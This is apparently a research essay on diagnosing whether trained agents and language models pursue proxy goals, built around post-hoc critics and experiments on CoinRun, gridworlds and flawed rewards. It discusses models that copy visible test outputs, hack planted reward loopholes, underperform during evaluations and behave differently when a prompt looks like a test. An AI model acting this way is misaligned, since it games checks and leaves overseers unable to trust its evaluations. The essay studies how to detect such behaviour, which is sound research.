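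The three J values are the average returns of the model, of random choices, and of the best possible policy with the model's relevant capabilities. If random choices build a 15 cm tower on average, the model averages 17 cm, and the best such policy would average 18 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

The team estimated that ceiling from subtasks. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest tower, using noisy measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. In a separate task, the same model only had to estimate one block's height. The team recorded its errors there, simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it believed tallest, and used the heights of the simulated towers as the ceiling. The team tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of their ceilings on at least some tasks, often because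 they took too few measurements.

An investigator could apply the same design to the coding model by removing the visible tests from the prompt and asking for a general solution to the same problem. If the model then writes correct programs, it could have done so when it copied the outputs, so lack of skill is no longer a good explanation for its low intended score. If it still fails, the two critics cannot show whether it would have written a correct program had it been able to.

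Everitt and colleagues measured effort towards a goal stated in the prompt, so their score does not identify an unstated one. Their ceiling also assumes that the model does its best on the subtasks. A model that underperformed on them would seem less capable than it is, so its failure on the main task would look like full effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models underperform in this way during evaluations, so an investigator should measure capability in more than one way before treating a low intended score as a lack of skill.

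## What no critic can settle: rewards and goals that behavior leaves open

Suppose a coding model has passed a capability check, so we know it can write correct programs, but it sometimes copies the expected outputs instead. Even with unlimited samples and two critics with no fitting error, an investigator might still be unable to determine the model's goal, because there are several sources of ambiguity. Different data would resolve some of them, but resolving others requires an assumption about how the model turns goals into actions, which data alone cannot supply.

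### Signals that agree on all the data

If the visible tests and the complete suite give the same score to every sampled answer, the two critics train on identical data, with identical labels, and have the same correct output at every prefix. Any difference between their predictions then comes from accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, so comparing them cannot show which goal the policy pursues.

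*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* concerns rewards that lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment. For example, doubling a reward or adding the same amount to it everywhere changes only its units. *Experimental unidentifiability* concerns rewards that fit the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior in some other environment. When a proxy and an intended goal agree on all the data, the ambiguity between them is normally experimental.

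Their illustration is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one rearranged grid, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

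If the experimenter can choose the consequences of every action, they can use a short procedure to recover the reward to any desired precision, apart from its units. The agent first chooses between pairs of states to remain in. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, and the same method finds the least rewarding one. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying put and gambling between the best and worst states. The odds at which it switches give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 27 experiments: 10 to find each extreme and 7 to narrow down the odds.

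The procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment. A trained network may not, and could get stuck in an unfamiliar maze. With language models, the investigator also has much less control over consequences, but can easily change the problems the models face. For example, planting a wrong expected output in one of the visible tests would give the two critics different targets, because a correct program would fail the visible tests and a program that passed them would be incorrect.

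The comparison requires someone to suspect already that the model's proxy goal is passing the visible tests. A model with a different proxy, such as resemblance to its training examples, might write correct programs for every planted problem, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that it aims at correctness.

Agreement between two rewards can also depend on how far training has gone. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized known proxy rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as the optimization became stronger. An investigator who examined only a policy from before the fall could find good scores under both rewards, even though the algorithm had optimized only the proxy.

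### Rewards that change the critic but not the policy

Like a reward of zero, any constant reward gives every policy an improvement gap of zero, and Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule it out as an explanation. An investigator comparing two specific signals can avoid this problem by checking that both vary. A nearly constant signal is more of a problem. If the visible tests are so lenient that at least 99.9% of continuations pass from any prefix, the gap for the proxy can never exceed 0.001, whatever the model pursues. Measuring the same gap for the reference model would reveal this, because that gap would be small too.

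*Reward shaping* creates a less obvious ambiguity. Developers often add small rewards for progress because a single reward at the end makes learning slow. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that never changes which policy is best. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and pays the following amount for moving from s to s′:

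$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When these payments are added up along a path, with the usual discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. If the potential is zero at the end, the whole sum is −Φ(s), where s is the starting state. This is the same for every path from s, so it cannot favor one action over another there. It does change the critic's target:

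$$V^{\pi}_{R+F}(s)=V^{\pi}_{R}(s)-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent edits a program over several steps, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 if the program passes at the end. Let the potential be 0.3 whenever the unfinished program compiles and 0 otherwise. A draft that compiles and has a 70% chance of passing has a shaped value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as a draft that does not compile and has a 40% chance of passing. The shaped critic therefore gives both drafts the same score, while a critic for the original reward scores the first 0.3 higher. The best next edit is the same under either reward.

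An investigator who subtracts one critic's output from the other's could mistake the effect of shaping for evidence about goals. If the potential equals the policy's own value function, the shaped critic outputs 0 in every state. Shaping lowers a state's value and all its action values by the same Φ(s), so it doesn't change the improvement gap or the soft advantage, which is used for policies trained with a penalty for drifting.

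But the investigator must include the reward given on the step itself. When reward comes only at the end, a token's action value equals the value of the longer prefix, but this is not true under shaping. If the agent can repair the broken draft, the repaired draft has a shaped value of only 0.4, the same as before the repair. Adding the 0.3 reward for making it compile gives the correct action value of 0.7.

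Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward that does not have the potential form changes the best policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them if the second learner's initial Q-values include the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically, so their behavior cannot show whether the training reward included the shaping term.

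### A different goal or a mistake in planning

The improvement gap and the goal-recognition methods compare behavior with what a competent agent would do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where the agent's competence is also unknown. They treat behavior as the product of a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner can include limited foresight, false beliefs and systematic biases.

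Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits every policy. The proof is that, for any policy π, there is a planner that outputs π no matter what reward it receives. More observations do not help, even from many environments, because this planner reproduces them all. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the result does not depend on anything specific to humans.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward, and they find that some of the simplest pairs are useless. One pairs the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. In another, the agent gets 1 for doing whatever π does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Any sensible explanation contains enough information to generate π, and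 a few more lines turn π into one of these pairs. These pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

They also argue that a sensible account of a person must be more complex than these empty ones, because it has to specify the person's many biases. This argument is qualitative, and it may be weaker for a small trained network whose errors follow a simple pattern. Another of their results applies more directly to such a network. If a planner maximizes a reward, a planner that minimizes the negative of that reward produces the same actions. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so simplicity cannot determine even the sign of the goal.

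Suppose the coding model chooses between copying the expected outputs and starting a general solution, and copies 80% of the time. Copying has an action value of 1.0 under the proxy and 0 under the intended goal. Starting a general solution has values of 0.9 and 0.8. If the model chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action value, the proxy fits its behavior exactly with β = 13.9. The intended goal fits equally well with β = −1.7, which describes a model that tends to avoid correct programs.

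Requiring β to be zero or more removes the second explanation. The intended goal then fits best at β = 0, which predicts copying half the time. After 100 independent choices in the same proportions, the data are more than 200 million times as likely under the proxy as under the intended goal. This evidence depends entirely on the assumption that the model tends to choose actions with higher values.

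Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Assuming perfect optimality is one way to make inference possible again. A common, weaker assumption is that errors are random, as in the calculation above. Other researchers specify particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the reward. If the assumption is wrong, though, more data may only make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer.

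When two given rewards are being compared, it seems reasonable to assume that the model does not systematically work against its own goal. False beliefs are harder to rule out. A model that is trying to satisfy the user may copy the outputs of the visible tests because it believes those tests are the full specification. The investigator can change this belief by stating in the prompt that the program must handle other inputs. If the model then writes a general solution, it becomes more plausible that it copied earlier because of a misunderstanding. If it keeps copying, that supports the proxy explanation, provided the model understood the instruction.

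### Means with high values

A critic estimates total future reward, so it gives high values to states that are useful but not rewarding in themselves. For a coding agent, opening the specification may raise the chance of a correct program from 0.3 to 0.8. The intended critic's value will rise by the same amount, but this doesn't show that opening files is the agent's goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 in a middle state and a large reward M in a goal state. When the agent tries to move on from the common state, it succeeds with a small probability ε. From the middle state it can stay or continue to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the common state.

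With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always tries to move on receives an average reward of about 1.12 per step in the long run. A state's value here is the total future reward above or below that average. The middle state's value is 16.8 higher than the common state's and only 2.1 lower than the goal's, although the agent receives a reward of −1 there. Someone who looked for the agent's goals by listing its high-value states would include the middle state.

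This confusion matters a great deal once someone trains on it. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of the value function into the true reward can produce the worst possible policy when M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is enough. The best policy for that mixture stays in the middle state forever and earns −1 per step.

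They describe the same pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key beyond it. Human choices can introduce this error into a reward model. If people compare single steps by how promising the resulting states are, but the training method treats their choices as judgments of immediate reward, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

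Both the investigator's signals could contain this mistake. The proxy may be a reward model trained on such choices, and human reviewers who score unfinished work may reward progress instead of success. Scoring only finished results avoids some of the problem, but an approved result may also be a means to something else.

Interventions can help show whether a policy pursues something as a means or as an end. An agent that collects keys only to open chests has no use for extra keys. The keys-and-chests agent collected extras, so it looked more like an agent whose goal was keys. An investigator can make a useful step useless and see whether the policy still takes it. If it does, habit could also be the explanation, so the result is better evidence of a goal when the policy has to go out of its way to take the step.

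*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that suggests another intervention. An agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. By this definition, a robot surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not become more attractive if it also guaranteed the patient's death.

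The investigator could tell the coding model that any program it writes will pass the visible tests, and arrange the environment so that this is true. If the model stops copying, that suggests it had been copying in order to pass. But on this definition an agent also intends the means to its final goal, so passing could still be a means to the user's approval. A developer may only need to know that the model will sacrifice correctness to pass tests, but someone predicting its behavior in a setting without tests also needs to know why it tries to pass them.

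### Recovering intentions after training

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes the stronger claim that, after ordinary training, no method can recover the outcome an agent intended. Its Theorem 1 applies to environments with more than one optimal policy. In the proof, an agent chooses between an upper and a lower branch. On each branch, one final action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Both first moves therefore have an optimal action value of 2, so we can't tell from these values which branch the agent expects to take.

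The proof is correct about what a value can show, but it is narrower than the claim. It uses a single example to show that no method can always work from the agent's Q-values alone. Someone with access to the frozen policy can run it and see which branch it takes or, if it breaks ties at random, run it repeatedly to see how often it takes each one. New samples from the policy, including those used to fit a post-hoc critic, therefore resolve this particular ambiguity.

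Yau and colleagues wanted to recover an agent's intention, by which they mean the future states that contributed to its Q-values during training. New runs may not reveal these states, because they can differ from what happens when the agent acts. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, overestimated its risk of going bust and stopped drawing cards too early. Simulated hands showed the agent's actual results, but not the overestimate that explained why it stopped early.

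Their solution is to record a *belief map* during training. For each state and action, the map stores the expected discounted number of later visits to every other state and action. The learning algorithm updates it alongside the Q-values, so the map multiplied by the reward gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a;s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

Here H is the belief map. The equality is exact when the algorithm stores both quantities in tables that start at zero, but it is not guaranteed for deep networks. GRPO and RLOO do not train a Q-function, so a language model trained with either has no belief map of this kind to recover.

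An investigator can still estimate a similar map for a frozen policy by counting the states it visits in new runs. This map would predict the policy's behavior very well. But R in the equation can be any reward, so even a perfect map doesn't show which reward, if any, explains why the policy goes where it does.

### A critic with no influence on the policy

Deleting a post-hoc critic would not change any of the policy's answers. Two policies that always behave alike have the same critics, even if one represents the test score internally and uses it to plan while the other follows a collection of habits. If "pursuing the proxy" means that a particular internal process causes the behavior, no critic fitted only to the behavior can reveal whether a policy is doing so.

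In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd argues that a critic could serve as an interface to a system's values. He describes an agent that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and uses a critic to evaluate those outcomes. The critic's estimate helps determine what the agent does and also trains its habits. If developers could read and edit this estimate, they would have a comparatively simple way to inspect and change the agent's goals. Herd suggests that human preferences may work like this, with the brain's dopamine system acting as the critic.

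*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in an introductory series on AI alignment, analyzes a similar design, in which a critic scores proposed replies and the agent looks for another when the score is low. The essay treats the critic as the part that sets the agent's goals, but those goals may still not be the ones the developers wanted. If human raters reward statements they believe, a critic can predict reward better by tracking the raters' beliefs than by tracking the truth. The essay also notes that current language models do not have separate actor, model and critic components.

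In model-free policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE or PPO, each update strengthens whatever computations helped produce a high-scoring answer, whether or not they involve reward. A model that passed a test by reasoning carefully about the input may become more inclined to reason carefully, without ever representing the test score. High reward during training is therefore compatible with many learned goals.

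That argument does not rule out a policy that pursues reward. Language models are pre-trained on plenty of text about tests, graders and scores, so a model may already be able to reason about its own evaluation when reinforcement learning begins. If that reasoning leads to high-scoring answers, training can strengthen it. Finding out whether this has happened in a given model requires experiments.

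A commenter on Herd's essay raises a related difficulty for systems that do have a critic. A person's reward system would respond strongly to heroin, but most people avoid it. The commenter argues that this preference is in the actor, shaped by a lifetime of learning, so the critic alone would give the wrong answer about what people prefer. Herd replies that when people think ahead, the critic also evaluates the predicted consequences of addiction, and that it still largely controls behavior. He accepts that habits can produce behavior without involving the critic.

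The exchange concerns critics that had some effect on the agent. PPO's critic influences training, but the finished model writes its answers without it. A post-hoc critic does not even influence training, though it can become part of a larger system if developers use it to guide a search, as in *KARL*. A critic fitted to the visible tests would then push the combined system towards passing them, but this preference would come from the search, not the frozen policy.

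A critic can help with some diagnoses even if it has no influence on the policy, since a measurement need not affect what it measures. If "pursuing the proxy" means reliably choosing proxy success over intended success when the policy could have either, the claim is about behavior. Critics can help find situations where the two options have very different values, and the investigator can then observe which one the policy chooses. A claim about the process behind that choice would require evidence from inside the model.

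### Policies that recognize a test

A policy might write general programs when a prompt looks like an evaluation and copy expected outputs otherwise. If all of the investigator's prompts look like evaluations, this policy gives the same answers as one that always writes general programs, so the labels and the critics are also the same. More samples of the same kind only make the critics more accurate about how the model behaves under test.

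Applying these critics to prompts from ordinary use would not reveal the problem. They would carry over what they learned from test prompts and probably predict correct programs, even though the policy behaves differently in ordinary use.

Even a small amount of suitable data could change this. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts look like ordinary use to the model, and it copies on all of them. If every other program is correct, the pass rate on the complete suite is 98%, and the failures could easily be mistaken for occasional errors. A good intended critic might find that they all come from one kind of prompt. But this is possible only if the investigator included such prompts, and a critic trained on so few examples may still miss the pattern.

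Real user requests are a useful source because they lack the usual signs of an evaluation. Scoring them takes a lot of work, since most users do not supply a complete test suite. Another option is to give the policy two versions of the same problem, one with a suspected sign of testing and one without. A clear difference between the scores would show that the sign matters. If there is no difference, the policy may still respond to a sign that nobody thought to vary, which is the same difficulty as guessing an unknown proxy.

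Rare triggers require many samples even when the prompts are realistic. If the policy changes its behavior on one request in 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of including a trigger. Other situations are too dangerous to create. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers an AI that is capable of taking over the world, where a failed test could leave nobody able to correct the mistake. A critic could predict such a system's behavior only by extrapolating from safer situations, which the system may be able to distinguish from the dangerous one.

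## Experiments on game-playing agents

In a video game, an experimenter can move the goal, change the walls and rerun the same agent as often as necessary. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun agents and also examined the critic trained alongside the policy. They did not fit a new critic after training, so they did not directly test the two-critic method, but their work shows what can go wrong when someone infers a policy's goal from a critic.

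### The coin, the wall and the critic

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The team trained its agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In these levels, an agent behaves the same way whether its goal is to reach the coin, reach the wall or move right.

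To find out what the critic responded to, the team compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic may have done well at its training task. An accurate critic's output would also rise towards the end of a training level, because the agent has fewer enemies left to survive and less time to wait for the reward. Most of the rise probably came from the falling risk of death, since with a discount of 0.999 per step, an agent certain to reach a coin 100 steps away already has a value of about 9.1 out of 10. The coin always stood by the end wall in training, so the wall alone was enough to predict the reward. The critic's error appears only in images that show the end of a level with no coin, where its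 output stays high although no reward is nearby.

Langosco and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each pixel affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the results did not rule out some influence from the coin.

The team then made the end wall permeable so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. A policy that sought the states this critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If those cases were independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

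Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Inferring the policy's goal from the state the critic valued most would therefore have wrongly identified the wall as the goal. The two networks extrapolated differently even though they had trained together on the same episodes and shared the layers that process the screen.

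### What carries over to a critic fitted later

A critic fitted after training could have its own network and would learn from a fixed policy, but neither difference would have helped it tell the coin from the wall. In the original training levels, the coin is always next to the wall, so a critic fitted on those levels could again predict the reward from the wall alone. A second critic, fitted to predict reaching the end of the level, would get essentially the same labels and would probably learn the same rule.

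A critic fitted after training can also rely on different features of the screen than the policy does, as the original critic did. Showing a critic images with and without a coin therefore tests only the critic. To test the policy, the investigator has to change what the agent sees and observe how it acts. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

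However, a critic of the same policy could be sensitive to the coin if it were fitted to episodes from levels where the coin has moved. For an agent that always runs right, the expected coin reward in these levels is high when the coin lies ahead on its route and zero once the agent has gone past. A critic fitted to enough of these episodes would learn to use the coin in its predictions, and deleting the coin from an image would sharply lower its output, even though the frozen policy would still run past coins. The image test could therefore give opposite results for two critics of the same policy, depending only on the levels that supplied their data.

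### How much varied data a critic needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it much less often in tests, and larger percentages reduced this further. They compared these results with how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a misplaced coin missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so their policies may not have ignored the coin completely.

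The extra levels changed the policy because the agent received less reward during training when it missed a coin there. A critic can still learn from these levels after the policy is frozen. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 images of the agent at the end wall. In 9,800 of them, the coin is there and the agent gets it, so the label is 1. In the other 200, the agent has already passed the coin and will get nothing, so the label is 0. A critic that uses only the wall minimizes its error by predicting 0.98 every time, for a mean squared error of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Learning to detect the coin would remove that error, but the improvement is small, and a critic with limited training might never learn to do it. With equal numbers of the two kinds of image, the error from ignoring the coin is 0.25, about 13 times as large.

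The investigator chooses the levels and has no reason to stop at 2%. But nobody fitted critics this way in the CoinRun experiments, so the percentage a critic would need is unknown.

More variety helps only if it separates the features that distinguish the possible goals. In another of the team's experiments, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The team then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials where the red line did not block the way, the mouse went to the gem 89% of the time. Moving the yellow line would never have revealed this preference, because its color and shape moved together. An investigator would have had to think of color before fitting separate critics for "reach the line" and "reach the yellow object".

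### Keys and chests

The same team built a game in which the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. It gets reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the number of keys limited the agent's reward.

The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and continued for the rest of the episode while chests stayed closed.

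In the training mazes, an accurate critic for chests would assign value to keys because they open chests, whatever the agent's goal. In the test mazes, a chest critic could learn that another key adds nothing once the agent has one for every remaining chest. If the agent then takes a long detour for an extra key, it loses chest reward or at least delays it.

Counting opened chests could fail to reveal a proxy goal. Suppose one agent opens three chests at steps 10, 20 and 30, while another collects every key first and opens the chests at steps 60, 70 and 80. Both earn 3 without discounting. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first earns 2.49 and the second 1.50. Before fitting the intended critic, the investigator therefore has to decide whether the intended goal includes speed.

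### A reward model frozen before the hacking

These games supply the intended reward, but an investigator studying a reward hacker usually has to get it from another source, possibly a reward model fitted before the hacking began. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this idea as part of a method for preventing reward hacking during training.

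The method checks new experience before the agent learns from it. When the reward for a step differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new step in its data and the other without it. A frozen estimate of return, built from the reward model and a value function, then scores both copies. The agent keeps the step only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Across seven tasks, agents trained this way did about as well on the intended goal as an *oracle*, an agent trained directly on the true reward.

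This method uses one evaluator to compare two policies, whereas the proposed diagnosis uses two critics to examine one policy. A control experiment in the paper is more relevant to the diagnosis. The team froze the reward model early, removed the check, and trained agents on the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed reward. A reward model that kept learning would have learned to predict the hacked reward too.

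The team trained the reward model on ordinary training rewards, using data in which those rewards agreed with the intended goal. For the four gridworlds, the team collected this data in versions of the games without the feature that made hacking possible. For the three simulated robots, random movements provided suitable data because they rarely triggered the false bonus.

| Task | Intended goal | How the agent can hack the reward | True performance with the frozen reward model |
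|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | Press a +5 cell repeatedly, using controls that move the box down | Matched the oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present | Far below the oracle |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Fell while the observed reward rose |
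| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay +10 | Matched the oracle |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm's tip to a target | Hold the tip in a small region for a +50 bonus | Matched the oracle |
| Ant | Make a legged robot run forward | Hit the ground hard at speed, which triggers a false sensor bonus | Matched the oracle on average |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Run with the front tip near the ground, which triggers a false sensor bonus | Matched the oracle |

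The five successes suggest that a model fitted to early data free of hacking can sometimes stand in for the intended goal. The failures had different causes. In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs ended below the worst oracle run. The safe version always included a supervisor, while the full game included one only half the time. The observed reward also stayed low, so the agents had not found the original hack, and Opryshko and colleagues attribute the result to errors in the reward model. In a separate test of their full method, they increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, which changed only the game's appearance. The method then detected hacking less consistently because the networks predicted rewards poorly for the unfamiliar input.

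In Tomato Watering, the observed reward rose well above what real watering could produce. The full method avoided this, but it used a simulator that tracked the real state of the tomatoes, so the two results cannot be compared fairly.

The Ant result is the most worrying for diagnosis. Average true performance was fine, but the agents collected about 2.7 times as much proxy reward as those trained with the full method, and the frozen model's predicted return tracked this inflated proxy instead of true performance. In the worst run, the prediction rose far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed. If an investigator used such a model to label a policy's behavior, the intended critic would learn to predict high values for a policy that no longer performed its task. The difference between the two critics could then nearly vanish in the cases where it should be largest.

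This check should be somewhat more reliable for a finished policy that trained on the ordinary reward, because that policy would never have encountered the frozen model. The Ant agents trained against the model and could learn to exploit its errors. But hacked behavior may look unlike anything in the early data, so the model could still misjudge it.

Small errors also accumulate when reward arrives at every step. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε per step, its total over n steps can be wrong by as much as

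$$\epsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With the team's usual gridworld settings (γ = 0.95 and n = 30), an error of ε per step could grow to 15.7ε, or 0.79 when ε is 0.05. A language model that gets one score at the end avoids this accumulation, but a single wrong score mislabels every prefix of the answer.

The early data must also represent the intended goal correctly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the early data already include reward for boosts, the reward model will learn to reward them, and freezing it will not help. For a coding model, an investigator might fit the reward model to programs written before the coding model learned to copy expected outputs, together with their visible-test results. The results on the seven tasks do not show whether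 this reward model would give low scores to later programs that copy expected outputs.

### Gridworlds with two known rewards

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small mazes in which an experimenter can measure both the proxy return and the intended return. In the first two, a mouse should find cheese. The proxy is to reach the top left corner in the first and a dish in the second. The third is a version of keys and chests whose proxy rewards keys as well as chests. The researchers trained the agents only on the intended reward and used the proxy reward only to evaluate them afterwards.

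The team calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal. In the first maze, most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, while those with the cheese in the corner are not. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels is distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α in average intended return. When α is 1%, the loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave such a policy in place.

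The experiments supported this argument. With standard training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner maze and the keys-and-chests maze kept failing in distinguishing levels until those levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The failing agents earned high proxy returns in the distinguishing levels, so they were not failing merely because they were lost.

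The team also tried training methods that look for levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible intended return minus the return the agent gets. This search requires no guess about the proxy. When a program calculated the best returns exactly, the method with the most flexible search prevented most of the failure at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But when it estimated the best return as the highest seen so far, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests maze, where the agent rarely got high returns by chance.

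An investigator could run a similar search on a frozen policy to find situations worth including in the critics' data. High regret would show that the policy had fallen short of the intended goal, but not why.

### A direct test of two critics

The mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would suit a test of whether critics fitted after training can reveal proxy goals, though the study did not fit critics to its finished agents for this purpose. Its training runs produced policies with varied behavior, including some that are hard to describe with a single goal. One set of 122 levels kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and varied the position of the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese in only some of these positions, and the area where they reliably did so was larger with better training methods or more distinguishing levels.

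An experimenter could run each frozen policy many times, label every state with both returns, and fit the two critics. The two labels would be identical in maze levels with the cheese in the corner, so the experimenter could fit pairs of critics to data in which the returns differ in 0%, 1% or 10% of levels. The experimenter could then compare the critics' predictions with actual returns in new levels where the returns always differ. This would measure how much of the data must come from such levels for post-hoc critics to predict both returns when they differ.

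Results from the dish maze would be especially easy to interpret because reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so the mouse can earn only one of the rewards when the two are apart. Suppose the cheese is 5 steps away, the dish is 12 steps away, and the mouse always goes to the dish. With a discount of 0.99, its proxy return is 0.90 and its intended return is 0. As in the corridor with the coin, the improvement gap could miss this failure, but a shortest-path calculation shows that the mouse could have earned an intended return of up to 0.96 by going to the cheese.

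The test should also compare the critic-based method with a simpler one, such as averaging the two scores over the same levels. It should include policies that fail in other ways, such as a mouse that wanders at random or cannot turn left, to see whether the critic-based method wrongly classifies them as seeking the dish.

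## Experiments on the behavior of language models trained with flawed rewards

Experimenters can plant a flaw in a language model's training reward, let the model find it, and later remove the flaw to see which answers depended on it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematics and coding problems, to detect hacking that doesn't show in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The paper's method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), estimates values by sampling and trains no critic, so it doesn't directly test the two-critic diagnosis, but it measures something that a critic fitted in the usual way leaves out.

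### Loopholes planted in mathematics and code

The team planted two kinds of loophole, one in the prompt and the other in the program that checked the answers. In the mathematics prompts, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. The coding prompts contained a full solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit any cheating. The mathematics checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the coding checker accepted any program that contained the word "else", even if it failed the tests.

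The team trained models with up to 14 billion parameters using RLOO. For each task, they also trained a comparison model without the loophole. They counted a model as hacking once it earned more reward with the loophole than the comparison model earned without it.

They labeled individual answers with counterfactual tests. If the prompt contained a correct hint, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. If the checker was flawed, they removed the flaw and scored the same answer again.

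One hacking model, trained from Qwen2.5-3B, solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems with the correct hint, 19.6% with no hint and 1.3% with a wrong hint. The comparison model solved about 27% in all three cases. The hacking model could therefore solve about a fifth of the problems without a hint, but it got nearly all of those wrong when given a wrong hint, so lack of skill explains only some of its failures.

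A pair of critics would give very different results for the two kinds of loophole. With the flawed mathematics checker, an investigator could fit the proxy critic to the checker's verdicts and the intended critic to grades based on the correct answers. The two critics' predictions would differ wherever the model tended to give a wrong negative number.

The hint in the prompt gives the correct answer. An answer key used as the intended-goal signal would therefore label every answer the same way as the training reward, and the two critics would agree even though the model was copying the hint. The investigator would need prompts with wrong hints, or a signal based on the reasoning as well as the answer.

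### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than doing the task. The model first writes a complete response. A program then cuts the chain of thought at several points, from early to late, and at each cut adds the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer immediately.

In mathematics, the program samples five answers at each cut and averages their proxy rewards. In coding, it samples one solution and records the fraction of tests passed, or 1 if the solution exploits the flawed checker. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. A high score means the model could have earned the reward with little of its written reasoning.

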